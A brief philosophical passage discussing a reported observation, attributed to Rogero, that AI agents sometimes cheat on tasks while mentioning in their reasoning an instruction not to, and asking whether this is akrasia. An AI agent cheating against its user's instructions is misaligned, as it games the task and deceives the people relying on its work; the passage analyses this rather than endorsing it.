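Rogero reports that agents sometimes cheat while referring in their reasoning to an instruction not to. This is the best case for akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement. Training for different settings can't fully explain the conflict, because the instruction appears in the same reasoning that leads to the cheating. But the instruction expresses the user's judgement, which a model may not share even when it mentions the instruction.
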